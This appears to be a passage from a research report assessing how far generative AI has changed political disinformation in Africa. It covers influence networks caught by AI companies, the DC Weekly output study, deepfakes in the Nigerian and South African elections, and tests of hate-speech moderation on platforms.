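Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a larger network of fake news outlets. The roughly 70 sites published 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly in line with the Congolese government's views on minerals and Rwanda. The sites had fake journalists, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted their work. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for readers in different regions. Anthropic's *Detecting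 and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no evidence that any government directed the network.

Many of its early followers were fake personas, so follower counts are a poor measure of how many Congolese read the articles. The network had built its own outlets instead of using existing ones, so it had to find readers for them.

Anthropic also found people using Claude to prepare material for Russian state media. At least one post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's text exactly. Sputnik already had an audience, so these users did not have to find one. Anthropic thinks AI let individual staff members produce far more than they could have without it, but it could not tell how much of the outlets' content came from Claude. AI may help a state broadcaster cut its payroll without bringing it more readers.

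Jones's *Nobody Talks Like This* describes a case from Sudan's civil war in which 50 accounts blamed the army and the Muslim Brotherhood for the country's suffering and praised the United Arab Emirates. Jones infers that the accounts used AI from their odd idioms, long dashes and repeated slogans. The inference is reasonable, but this is weaker evidence than a match with a company's records, because people can also write this way.

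### More output without a loss of credibility

The best measurement of what AI changes inside an influence operation comes from DC Weekly, a site aimed at Americans that posed as a Washington news outlet. It was part of a Russian campaign that also spread stories through media in West Africa and Egypt. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites and changed little except the name of the source. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories with the slant they wanted. They left some of the model's notes in the published text, which allowed researchers to date the change.

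Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles from the eight months around the site's switch to AI. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as the baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They can't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

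Individual articles also covered a wider mix of subjects. The researchers used a topic model to estimate the share *p* of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares, −Σ *p* log *p*. Entropy is zero if an article is about a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is only indirect evidence about the range of the whole site, but the operators also began drawing on more varied sources, including Fox News and Russian state media.

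To test quality, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after, and showed them to 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.51).

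The experiment used only ten articles per period, all on one subject, so it could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Participants were paid to read, and the researchers did not measure how many people visited the site. The study is therefore evidence that production rose with no detected loss of quality, but not that the audience grew.

The result is still striking because the old method, copying and pasting, already cost almost nothing. AI improved on it by giving the operators original wording and control over the slant. Most of these articles were probably there to make the site look genuine, so that readers would believe the dozen or so false stories planted among them. One of those, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought yachts, reached tens of thousands of people on social media and some members of the US Congress. AI filler could make a fake African news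 site look genuine in the same way, even if hardly anyone reads it.

### Volume and response compared

| Operation | Operator | Use of AI | Output | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 2024 | People in Rwanda | Short posts in three languages | Over 650,000 messages, an unknown share of them by AI | Nine likes, replies or shares at most on the posts OpenAI found; some hashtags trended |
| Ghana, 171 accounts | Unknown | Posts and profile photos | Often ten or more posts a day per account | Likes mostly from each other |
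| "Empowering Ghana" | DigitSol | Articles, posts and comments | A website and pages on six platforms | Few real comments; Category 2 |
| Kenya, 2024 | Partly paid influencers, it appears | Pictures and profile photos | More than a dozen hashtags | Far less than the protesters' hashtags |
| "Stop News" | Russian marketing company | Scripts, translation, newsreader | 50 YouTube and 56 TikTok videos | 5,100 views per YouTube video; Category 2 |
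| "No Bell" | User in Russia, probably | Articles and posts | 42 articles confirmed | 77 publications, many in established media; low Category 4 |
| "Fish Food" | Rybar network | Comments, translation, plans | Batches of posts; no African campaign found | 57 to 150,000 views within one batch; top of Category 3 |

Operations that had to build their own audiences used AI to publish more, but few people noticed the content. The operations that reached people did so through channels they had not built with AI, such as an account with 600,000 followers, a state broadcaster or a newspaper. These cases offer little evidence that cheap mass content increased reach per dollar, and none of them tests microtargeting or persuasive chatbots.

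Operations that achieved almost nothing with AI cannot have gained much from it. "No Bell" achieved more, but the earlier use of ghost writers suggests that it would have done well without AI too. AI therefore probably added little, at least to the operations that were caught.

### What about the operations nobody caught?

Investigators may be catching mostly the incompetent operations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 operations use AI, and that 90 are clumsy and fail while ten are skilful and succeed. If investigators catch half of the clumsy ones and a tenth of the skilful ones, they will publish 45 failures and one success. Readers would conclude that AI operations almost never work, although one in ten does. The real published cases are consistent with this, because many of the operators gave themselves away with leaked instructions, repeated phrases or obviously fake followers.

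Early detection could also make operations look weaker than they would have become. This probably matters less for the African cases, because the Ghanaian network that NewsGuard found had been running for about nine months, and "Stop News" was still struggling almost a year after its first exposure. There is also a bias toward detecting successful operations, because a false story that reaches millions of people attracts journalists and fact-checkers. But they may not find out who wrote the story or whether AI was involved.

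Open-weight models widen the gap in the evidence because anyone can run them on their own computer, where no company sees the prompts. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examined whether small open-weight models could run an influence operation and concluded that even individuals with ordinary hardware can now use strong propaganda tools. In its tests, AI personas kept a very stable style, which helps an operator sustain a character but may also help investigators recognise it.

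A user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but ChatGPT refused. The campaign apparently went ahead anyway. OpenAI learned this only because the same user later asked ChatGPT, rather than a local model, to polish progress reports. These described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Yet the posts that investigators found did no better than the African ones. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular cartoon on one art site had 108. The user also reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts within days.

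Researchers can still see public posts written with open-weight models. Clemson and NewsGuard found their networks from public activity on X, without access to anyone's prompts. Private messaging is a bigger gap in the evidence. Most of the African cases come from X, which is relatively easy to search but, as DFRLab acknowledges, is not among Kenya's three most used platforms. An operation that sent AI-written voice notes to WhatsApp groups in Hausa or Lingala could reach many more voters without leaving public posts for outsiders to count.

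Leaks show that AI companies' reports can miss a lot. According to Layan and Peruchon, leaked internal documents from the Company, Prigozhin's former network, describe secret meetings with a senior figure in South Africa's governing party. No AI company's records would have revealed those meetings.

Engagement is also a poor measure of persuasion, because people can believe a post without liking or sharing it, and some operators don't try to go viral. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts and used Claude to decide which posts they should like, share or answer. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts and mostly promoted moderate views over a long period. None of their posts went viral, but the operators weren't aiming for that, so judging the method by likes and shares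 would wrongly make it look like a failure. Anthropic's summary says that the clients were in several countries outside the United States but does not name them, so this can't be counted as an African case.

Views give a better upper limit than likes, because a post that nobody sees can't persuade anyone directly. Suppose all 255,000 views of the "Stop News" videos on YouTube came from different African voters, and one in 500 of them changed their vote. That would be 510 votes, spread over all of French-speaking Africa and nearly a year of videos.

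## Have deepfakes misled voters in African elections?

Suspected or confirmed deepfakes have circulated before elections in Nigeria and South Africa, and some party supporters welcomed them. There is little evidence about how many people believed the deepfakes, and none of the studies discussed here measured their effect on votes.

### A disputed recording in Nigeria

Shortly before Nigeria's presidential election of 25 February 2023, an audio recording spread on social media in which leaders of the opposition People's Democratic Party seemed to plot to rig the vote. The voices were supposedly those of the party's candidate Atiku Abubakar, his running mate Ifeanyi Okowa, and Sokoto state governor Aminu Tambuwal.

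The recording is a well-known example of a suspected election deepfake, but it isn't certain that anyone used AI to make it. *Testing the fault lines* (Finlay, Makena and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fact-checker at Dubawa, a West African organisation, spent many hours analysing it with sophisticated software and could not establish whether it was real. Others concluded that someone had doctored it, which could mean voice cloning or ordinary editing.

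A voter who received the recording on a phone had even less chance of settling the question. Fact-checkers can often debunk a recycled video by finding the original, but they can't do this with an invented recording because no original exists. Audio is therefore one of the more plausible areas for AI to give forgers an advantage.

Atiku came second. His defeat shows little about the recording's effect, because Nigerians were also dealing with shortages of fuel and banknotes, and religion and ethnicity played a large part in the campaign.

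### False endorsements in South Africa

South Africa held national and provincial elections on 29 May 2024. The African National Congress (ANC) had been in power since 1994. A new party led by former president Jacob Zuma, uMkhonto weSizwe (the MK Party), was competing for the ANC's voters.

*AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025) describes three AI-made videos of famous Americans. In one, President Joe Biden threatened South Africa with sanctions if the ANC won. In another, Donald Trump endorsed the MK Party. The third showed the rapper Eminem attacking the ANC and supporting the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a radical left-wing party.

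It is unclear how convincing these videos were. Gondwe writes that the Biden video imitated his voice and delivery with "uncanny accuracy". Finlay and colleagues call the Biden and Trump videos "shallow fakes" that are easy to identify. Neither study tested the videos on viewers.

People also invented endorsements of the MK Party without AI. One false claim was that the singer Lira had joined the party. Another was a forged statement on the letterhead of the National Union of Metalworkers, telling members to vote for the party. The forgery needed only a copied logo, and it supposedly came from an organisation whose members could vote in the election. It could easily have helped the party more than Trump's supposed support, although nobody compared their effects.

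The most inflammatory fake of the campaign was an isiZulu voice recording in which a man posing as Bheki Mtolo, the ANC's secretary in KwaZulu-Natal province, said he wanted to poison the "rotten old Zulu women" who had voted for the MK Party. It may not have used AI either, as Finlay and colleagues list it separately from the AI-made items. Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, thought attempts to stir up ethnic tension in the province had largely failed.

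### How much false content used AI?

Finlay and colleagues made a rough count by searching Africa Check's archive around elections in four countries and collecting every item of "fake content", meaning false claims that unknown people made up to spread on social media. The count excludes false statements by named politicians.

| Election | Items | Made with AI | Misused images or video | Other common methods |
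|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya 2022 | 34 | No AI category | 4 (12%) | Graphics imitating news outlets: 21 (61%) |
| Nigeria 2023 | 48 | No AI category | 12 (25%) | No particular device to make the claim convincing: 23 (48%) |
| Senegal 2024 | 11 | None confirmed; one unverified recording | 1 (9%) | Fake polls: 3 (27%) |
| South Africa 2024 | 21 | 2 (9%) | 8 (38%) | Copied branding, such as letterheads: 6 (28%) |

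An item can use more than one method, and the study gives slightly higher totals for Kenya and Nigeria elsewhere (36 and 49).

The South African figure is the most useful, because Africa Check's staff thought they had captured most of the fake content circulating there. The two AI-made items were the Biden and Trump videos. If the Mtolo recording also used AI, the AI-made share would rise from 9% to 14%. Misused images and videos were four times as common as AI-made items.

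Real footage with false captions was probably popular because it suited the claims people wanted to support. The largest group of South African items, nine of the 21, made false claims about the election process, mostly that someone was rigging it. Footage of officials carrying ballot boxes is easy to find, and a false caption can make it look like evidence of rigging. One video that people shared as proof that the ANC was importing voters actually showed Mozambicans registering for their own country's election.

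A count of items doesn't show how many people saw each one, and fact-checkers miss some. The Nigerian table has no category for fake recordings, even though the disputed audio was widely shared. *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), an article by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that allAfrica republished, claims that deepfakes linking candidates to terrorism "filled" social media before the 2023 vote. Africa Check's archive doesn't support that for the eight weeks around the election, but some of the fakes could have circulated earlier or on channels Africa Check did not monitor.

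The table also can't show whether AI's share is growing. The zero in 2022 and the 9% in 2024 come from elections in different countries, and Africa Check's capacity differed between them. Senegal voted only two months before South Africa, and its small sample contained no confirmed AI-made item. Measuring a trend would require the same count in the same country at two elections.

### Two accounts of South Africa in 2024

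*Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen, 2024) found few examples of AI-made disinformation and concluded that it did not appear to have had a significant impact. Gondwe writes that highly convincing AI content "saturated" WhatsApp groups. The two accounts measured different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

Van Damme and colleagues wrote their paper for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation. They used three indirect indicators: how much AI-made disinformation they could find, signs of foreign manipulation, and changes in public trust in government and the media. They also quoted Africa Check's judgement that there was "far less AI-powered false information than anticipated".

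The evidence on trust is weak. Trust in South African news media fell from 61% in 2022 to 57% in 2024, still well above the global average of 40%. Many things could have caused the fall, and a deepfake could take votes from a party without affecting trust in the news.

The scarcity of AI incidents is better evidence, but only for places where researchers could look. The paper's map of political communities covers X between 29 April and 4 June 2024. Van Damme and colleagues chose X because politicians, journalists and commentators gather there. The map leaves out WhatsApp, which 96% of South Africans use according to a figure they cite. (Only about three-quarters of South Africans are online, so the figure presumably refers to internet users.)

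On X, they found disinformation that relied little on AI. Influencers sold their services to parties, and some attacked a party in one campaign and promoted it in another. On 26 May, MK Party members stormed the electoral commission's storage facilities and posted real photographs of blank ballot boxes, suggesting that someone was stealing votes.

Gondwe studied WhatsApp groups, which Van Damme and colleagues could not see. Between 26 February and 30 June 2024, research assistants collected 22,384 messages from 6,283 users in 47 politically active groups. They found the groups through public invitation links and their own contacts, so the groups do not represent South African WhatsApp users in general. Someone who joins a party's WhatsApp group is probably more interested in politics, and more partisan, than most voters.

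The article does not report how many of the 22,384 messages contained AI-made material. Its main percentages describe tactics that people can use without AI: among messages flagged as disinformation, 41% appealed to fear, 32% appealed to racial, religious or other identities, and 27% imitated journalism.

### Could Gondwe's tool recognise AI?

Gondwe's team analysed the messages with MyFactChecker, an AI-powered tool that he says compares claims with verified databases, identifies emotional tone and sorts disinformation into types. These tasks differ from detecting whether AI made a video or recording, and the article gives no accuracy figure for such detection.

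He also notes that nobody has yet peer-reviewed the tool for African languages. Bilingual coders therefore checked its classifications of tone and type and corrected them where needed. Two people coded a random 10% of messages in each round and agreed very closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. But it measures only agreement, so it would also rise if both coders mistook a strange but real recording for a deepfake.

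This hardly matters for the Biden and Trump videos, which Africa Check had independently identified as fakes. It matters more for lesser-known material, such as recordings in which the EFF leader Julius Malema supposedly called for taking land back from white South Africans. Gondwe calls them deepfakes but says that most clips were based on true events. Some could have been edited recordings of real speeches.

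His figures for reach need even more caution. He counts over 158,000 views for the Trump video by adding the number of members in the groups where it appeared to its views on sites such as TikTok and YouTube. He calls this an upper limit because the same person could be counted several times.

The estimate of 173,000 viewers for the Eminem video is supposedly the combined membership of several large EFF groups. WhatsApp allows about 1,000 people in an ordinary group, so all 47 groups in the study could have had only about 48,000 members together. Either the estimate includes people outside those groups or it is wrong.

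The best-documented example of spread is much smaller. Gondwe's diagram shows the Trump video spreading from a group of more than 500 people to five others through three people who belonged to several groups. He says this is only part of what he observed.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

A few fakes circulating widely in partisan groups would explain most of the difference. If each of the three celebrity videos had appeared once in every one of the 47 groups, they would have accounted for 141 messages, or 0.6% of the total. One researcher could then report finding only three distinct fakes while another reported finding fakes in every group.

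Accounts still differ on how common AI disinformation was. "Saturated" suggests far more than 0.6%, while Van Damme and colleagues describe its presence as limited. Someone could settle this by counting the AI-made messages in Gondwe's dataset and comparing how often they and other false messages were forwarded. For now, the evidence better supports Gondwe's claim that AI fakes circulated in private groups than his claim that they dominated those groups.

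Gondwe's explanation for their spread also suggests that AI played a modest role. He found that messages gained traction when group administrators or very active members posted them, and that AI-made stories often spread more because of who sent them than because of their technical quality. If so, an old photograph from a respected administrator could spread as widely as an AI-made story, though Gondwe did not compare the two.

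### South Africa's municipal elections of 2026

AI tools had become much better and cheaper by the time South Africans voted in municipal elections on 4 November 2026. *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes Tom Gshlain, a researcher at the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, as saying that making anyone appear to say anything can cost less than a mobile data bundle. His organisation found AI-generated videos, posts and party scorecards on Facebook, X and TikTok. He also cited a video in which Nelson Mandela, who died in 2013, seemed to advise people not to vote for the ANC. He gave no figures for how common such content was.

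Africa Check examined a picture of President Cyril Ramaphosa leaning out of a car and throwing money to people. An AI-image detector found a high chance that AI had made it, according to allAfrica's *Ignore AI-Generated Image of ANC Leader Ramaphosa 'Buying Votes'* (2026). Detectors make mistakes, so this result is weaker evidence than tracing the picture to its creator would be.

Two fake graphics from October allow a closer comparison between AI and older methods. One claimed that the Democratic Alliance (DA) welcomed "all asylum seekers from Africa", and Africa Check saw signs of AI in it (allAfrica's *Graphic Claiming South African Political Party DA 'Welcomes All Asylum Seekers* (2026)). The other used the branding of the public broadcaster, SABC, and showed the ANC's secretary-general demanding that officials credit his party with the votes of people who died during apartheid, according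 to allAfrica's *No, South African Politician Fikile Mbalula Didn't Say 'People Killed During Apartheid* (2026). Someone could have made the second graphic in any image editor, and forgers in Kenya made at least 21 graphics in the style of news outlets in 2022. AI may have saved the maker of the DA graphic some time, but this type of fake already worked without AI.

Simple edits could also attract an audience. A doctored poster gave an EFF candidate a false name and a swollen head, and a post sharing it got more than 20,000 views and 230 likes (Africa Check's *Ignore Doctored Election Poster Naming 'Mpho Makaka' As EFF Candidate* (2026)).

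Misleading captions on real footage were common again. A TikTok video posted two days before the election claimed to show vote rigging in Rustenburg, but it showed officials transporting a sealed ballot box for home visits, as allAfrica's *Video of South African Electoral Commission Officials Transporting Ballots Is Not Evidence* (2026) explains. Africa Check had debunked a very similar video in 2024. The head of the electoral commission also mentioned videos of staff shared without context when he described attempts to discredit the vote, according to ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026).

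Some uses of AI were not attempts to deceive. In August the ANC published an AI-made parody of two DA politicians, about a minute long. The journalist Hein Kaiser (2026) reported the DA's objection in *DA slams ANC over parody of Tania Campbell and Ekurhuleni mayoral candidate*. A parody can hurt a candidate even when everyone knows it is fake, but it should be compared with a cartoon or a comedy sketch, which parties have long had.

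Real411, a South African service for reporting harmful online content, received 184 complaints in August 2026, about 110 of them related to elections. Moxii Africa's *Electoral stakeholders target online disinformation ahead of local government elections* lists the recurring themes as claims of collusion between parties, fake advertisements for jobs at the electoral commission, unproven corruption allegations, and legitimate criticism mixed with speculation. By 20 October, the commission had received more than 700 complaints about election disinformation (Moxii Africa's *IEC receives more than 700 complaints over election disinformation ahead of polls* (2026)).

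These totals do not measure AI's share, and they probably miss most private messages. Of 34 complaints that ITWeb describes, 20 concerned X and only three concerned WhatsApp, even though WhatsApp is far more popular in the country. People seem more likely to report strangers' posts than messages from friends.

### Nigeria before the 2027 election

Nigeria is due to vote again in January 2027, with Atiku and Peter Obi challenging President Bola Tinubu. Lois Ugbede, an editor at Dubawa, told Deutsche Welle in November 2026 that AI-driven disinformation was "becoming commonplace". She gave no numbers, but her organisation monitors this material daily, so her impression counts as some evidence.

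She singled out parties that use pictures of inflated crowds to look popular. These pictures may matter more than fake celebrity endorsements. The Benin experiment suggested that voters may care about what people elsewhere are likely to do, and a picture of a packed stadium makes them think a candidate has a chance of winning.

AI makes such pictures easier to produce, but people could already exaggerate a candidate's support in several ways. In Senegal in 2024, someone shared a 2021 video of a crowd cheering President Macky Sall as if it showed support for Amadou Ba, his party's candidate. Three of the 11 Senegalese items were fake polls. In Kenya in 2022, forgers altered a video to make a crowd seem to chant that everything was possible without William Ruto, who went on to win.

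Old footage is still used in Nigeria too. Facebook posts from around August 2026 presented a 2023 video of the politician Ned Nwoko campaigning for Atiku as new (allAfrica's *Old Video of Nigerian Politician Ned Nwoko Campaigning* (2026)). Babatunde (2026), in *AI and the Rise of Synthetic Media*, argues that Nigeria has lived with fabricated claims for decades and that AI lets people make convincing ones more cheaply and spread them further. The operations in the previous section are better evidence of cheaper production than of wider spread.

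The Nigerian electoral commission is also investigating photographs in its preliminary voter register that appear to be AI-generated. These may be a sign of fraud or poor record-keeping, but nobody made them to persuade voters.

### Did people believe the fakes?

The most direct evidence on whether people believe fake content comes from group sessions that Finlay and colleagues held with 40 media students, one session in each of the four countries they studied. They showed the students real examples of fake content without Africa Check's verdicts. Some students in Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal believed the examples. The Kenyans were surprised to learn that graphics with news outlets' branding were false.

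So even media students can fall for a fake made without AI. The sessions did not compare such fakes with AI-made ones, so they don't show whether AI makes fakes more convincing. With about ten students per country, they were also too small to reliably estimate how many voters would be fooled.

The students' habits suggest that people who share election disinformation don't necessarily believe it. Nearly half of the men and more than a third of the women said they at least sometimes shared it to entertain others. An Eminem video attacking the ANC seems like something people would share for that reason.

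Members of the WhatsApp groups that Gondwe studied seemed to take some fakes seriously. MK Party supporters treated a fake endorsement from Trump as a diplomatic breakthrough, and users dismissed corrections as propaganda or foreign meddling. But Gondwe could see only what people posted, and he says his data cannot reveal what they privately believed. He also argues that members who doubt a message often keep quiet to avoid conflict with the group, which would make the groups look more convinced than they were.

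The share of South Africans who felt confident about recognising fake news fell from 62% in 2023 to 52% in 2025/26, according to the electoral commission's survey, cited in allAfrica's *SA Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026). This could mean that fake news was fooling more people, or that people had become more careful.

| Fake | Evidence of circulation | Evidence of belief |
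|---|---|---|
| Nigerian vote-rigging audio, 2023 (AI use uncertain) | Widely shared, no count | None measured |
| Biden video, 2024 | Several large WhatsApp groups | Anti-ANC groups took it as confirming their suspicions |
| Trump video, 2024 | At most about 158,000 views (Gondwe) | MK Party groups celebrated it |
| Eminem video, 2024 | 173,000 viewers claimed, a doubtful figure | EFF groups promoted it |
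| Ramaphosa picture, 2026 | Shared on X and Facebook, no count | None measured |
| EFF poster, 2026 (edited image) | Over 20,000 views (Africa Check) | None measured |

### Could the Trump video have changed the result?

Gondwe defines political influence as effects on what groups talk about and identify with, and does not claim the videos changed votes. A rough calculation shows how large an effect the videos could have had.

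If all 158,000 views of the Trump video had come from different registered voters, and one in 500 of them had switched to the MK Party, the party would have gained 316 votes. The number of persuadable viewers was probably much lower, because the video spread mainly through groups that already supported the party.

The video could instead have encouraged supporters to vote. In Kenya, the electoral commission's text messages raised turnout by 0.3 percentage points. If the video had the same effect across all 158,000 viewers, the party would have gained 474 votes. About 16 million South Africans voted for a parliament of 400 seats, so each seat took around 40,000 votes on average. To win the party one seat, the video would have had to gain a vote from about one viewer in four.

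Similar numbers could matter much more in a municipal ward, where a few hundred votes can decide the winner. But a deepfake of an American president has viewers across the country, and to change a ward result it would have to reach many voters in that ward. A false story about a local candidate would probably do this better.

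## Do gaps in platform moderation increase what AI adds?

A false story about a local candidate does more damage if the platform leaves it up, and social media companies often fail to enforce their own rules in African countries. But weak moderation helps people who make false or hateful content by hand as well as those who use AI. It could therefore increase the total harm even if AI adds little to what people can do without it.

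### Adverts that broke the rules

Global Witness, a campaign group in London, has run the most direct tests. Its researchers submit adverts containing blatant hate speech, schedule them for a later date, see whether the platform approves them, and delete them before they go live. Facebook says it holds adverts to an "even stricter" standard than ordinary posts, so if it approves an advert, it would probably miss the same words in a post.

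Global Witness' *Now is the time to kill* describes a test during Ethiopia's civil war. The group took 12 examples of Amharic hate speech from Facebook posts that people had already reported, and submitted them as adverts. Facebook approved all 12. Its owner, Meta, admitted that Facebook should have rejected them, but when the group submitted two more a week later, Facebook approved those within hours. Seven of the 12 original posts had already disappeared from Facebook. If moderators had removed them, Facebook was approving words it had previously judged unacceptable.

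The group repeated the test in Kenya shortly before the August 2022 election. Facebook at first rejected some of the English adverts, but only for swearing and bad grammar, and approved them once the researchers had corrected the language, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech* (2022). Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, which monitors hate speech, complained that Facebook had meanwhile kept rejecting the commission's own peace messages, as Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech* reports.

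Two later tests in South Africa covered more platforms. Global Witness' *We need to kill them* (2023) used hate speech against migrants, and a test that Fortune reported in December 2023 used abuse aimed at women journalists.

| Test | Adverts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2022 | 14 in Amharic | Facebook approved all |
| Kenya, 2022 | 20 in English and Swahili | Facebook approved all, some after corrections |
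| South Africa, June 2023 | 38 in English, Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu | TikTok and YouTube approved all; Facebook rejected two |
| South Africa, December 2023 | 40 in the same four languages | Facebook and TikTok approved all; YouTube approved all but limited the audience for 21; X halted two |

Facebook approved 110 of the 112 adverts. Each sample is small. If Facebook caught a fifth of such adverts in Amharic, it would still approve 14 in a row about one time in 23. But the results were similar in three countries.

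Moderation failed almost as often in English as in other languages, so language was not the main problem. In the two South African tests, platforms rejected or halted three of 70 English submissions, one of 70 in Afrikaans, and none of 134 in Xhosa and Zulu, which may mean moderation is slightly better in English. TikTok told Global Witness that its software had correctly flagged the December adverts and that a human moderator had wrongly overruled it. If so, better software for Zulu would not have solved the problem.

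These tests measure how platforms handle hate speech in adverts, so they are only indirect evidence about false claims in ordinary posts. Meta also says it may review adverts again after they go live, but the researchers never let theirs go live.

### TikTok before Kenya's 2022 election

For *From Dance App to Political Mercenary* (2022), Odanga Madung, one of the two researchers who had investigated Kenya's paid influencers, searched public TikTok videos for names of candidates, parties, places and ethnic groups. He collected 132 videos containing incitement or manipulated media from 33 accounts. The videos had more than 4 million views in total.

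A clip of William Ruto at a rally, with a caption saying he hated Kikuyus and wanted revenge, had over 445,000 views. A video with a doctored picture of a candidate in a bloodstained shirt had over 505,000 views. Others imitated newspaper front pages or a Kenyan television bulletin with an invented opinion poll. Another was a remake of one of the 2017 "Real Raila" attack videos, with Ruto as the villain instead of Odinga.

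Madung attributes the large audiences mainly to TikTok's recommendation system, which fills each user's For You page with videos from accounts the user may not follow. Many of the videos had far more views than their accounts had followers. Several versions of a fake Netflix documentary got only hundreds of views on other platforms, while those on TikTok got over 8,000. He had no data on which videos TikTok recommended, so searches and sharing could account for some of the views. His sample also can't show how common such videos were, because he went looking for them.

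Still, the study matters for judging what AI adds because it came out in June 2022, months before ChatGPT. If Madung is right, a recommendation system was already giving crude fakes a mass audience, at no cost to the people who made them.

### Moderators and languages

Former TikTok moderators told Madung how such videos could stay up. One of them, Gadear Ayed, reviewed 1,000 videos a day, which works out at about 29 seconds each in an eight-hour shift. She once had to moderate videos in Hebrew, which she doesn't speak, and she had no means of checking whether a video was real. She did not say she had worked on Kenyan videos, so her account is evidence about TikTok's methods in general.

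Software has difficulty with context too. One Kenyan video imitated an advert for a detergent that removes "madoadoa", Swahili for stains, and then named ethnic groups as the stains. A Kenyan who remembers the violence after the 2007 election would recognise the threat, especially as the video included pictures of past violence, but a program that looks for violent words could easily mistake it for a real advert.

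An internal Facebook audit in 2020 found that the platform had no automated detection of hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two largest languages, according to a Vice News report that Media Matters cites. By the end of 2021 Meta said it had expanded its capacity to review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya and had built software to detect hate speech and ethnic slurs (quoted in DFRLab's *Influential Ethiopian social media accounts stoke violence along ethnic lines* (2021)). About six months later, the Amharic adverts still got through Facebook's moderation.

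The companies publish large figures that are of little use for judging moderation in any one country. Meta said it had acted on more than 37,000 pieces of hate speech in Kenya in the six months to April 2022. But it would not say how much hate speech it missed during the election, according to Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022), so nobody outside the company can work out what share it caught. It has also refused to say how many moderators it has in countries where English is not the main language. TikTok said in 2023 that 40,000 people worked on safety and that its moderators covered more than 70 languages, including Xhosa and Zulu, but it did not say how many people covered each language.

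Platforms have since lost some of this capacity. Global Witness cites reports from 2023 that Meta had lost hundreds of moderators worldwide, some of them in Africa, and that X had cut 15% of its trust and safety staff. *Digital Threats to Elections* (Watson and Habte, 2024) also describes companies dismantling teams in Africa that were already short of resources.

### Promises for the 2026 and 2027 elections

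In October 2026, before the latest elections, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok signed an agreement with South Africa's electoral commission to fight disinformation, according to Moxii Africa's *IEC signs Big Tech pact to combat poll disinformation*. X did not sign, although it had drawn most of the complaints that ITWeb described.

Meta, Google and Microsoft have pledged to help Nigeria's electoral commission tackle false claims (Suleiman, *Meta, Google, Microsoft to support INEC in tackling false claims*, 2026). TikTok has set up a task force for the January 2027 vote and an in-app election information centre, with videos by the fact-checkers at Dubawa on recognising manipulated content (allAfrica, *Dubawa, TikTok Partner to Tackle Election Misinformation Ahead of 2027 Polls*, 2026). TikTok also restricts political advertising and has helped train more than 300 journalists (Precious, *TikTok,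 NUJ train over 300 journalists to tackle misinformation*, 2026).

Platforms' records give reason to doubt their promises. Facebook, Twitter and TikTok all promised to limit misinformation before Kenya's 2022 election, but Madung's *Opaque and Overstretched, Part II* describes how false claims of victory and stories of political kidnappings spread in the days after the vote. The platforms looked partisan because they labelled some premature claims of victory and missed others. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) reviewed more than 200 election measures in 27 countries over seven years and found them formulaic and ineffective. Watson and Habte consulted over 100 experts and practitioners and concluded that training individual journalists has little effect if their newsrooms can't put the lessons into practice.

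Fact-checkers face both commercial and political limits. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its partnerships with outside fact-checkers in the United States. That did not by itself end its African partnerships, but it showed that the company was willing to drop such partnerships. allAfrica's *What Gets Fact-Checked?* (2026) reports on interviews with 19 fact-checkers in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Those in Cameroon mostly avoided politics out of fear and checked rumours about accidents and celebrities instead. Those in Kenya described harassment. An election lie in Cameroon may therefore go uncorrected even if a platform would act on a correction.

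### Does AI gain more where moderation is weak?

One supposed advantage of AI is that it can reword or disguise content to get past a platform's filters. This helps little if the filters hardly work. If a platform lets through a share *p* of prohibited material, perfect evasion can multiply the amount that gets through by at most 1/*p*. Where only a fifth gets through, that is a factor of five. Facebook approved 98% of the Global Witness adverts, so evasion could have added at most about 2%. Evasion could probably add more for posts, because users can report a post after it appears, but the same logic applies. It also applies to rewording posts so that they don't look like copies, which the Kenyan network defending the 2024 tax bill did not do.

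Madung's evidence also supports the sceptical view. The Kenyan videos did not need AI to get past moderators or find an audience. If recommendation systems caused most of the harm, the obvious remedy is to change those systems. Madung suggests that TikTok consider switching recommendations off at sensitive times if it can't control them.

The opposing argument is that weak moderation makes it more useful to produce bad posts in large numbers, because they all stay up and each has some chance of being seen. A strict platform would delete most of them. Recommendation systems could strengthen this effect. In Madung's sample, two of the 132 videos had nearly a quarter of the views. If a video's success is largely luck, someone who can make 1,000 videos instead of ten has many more chances of a hit. His findings could then mean that AI would add most on TikTok.

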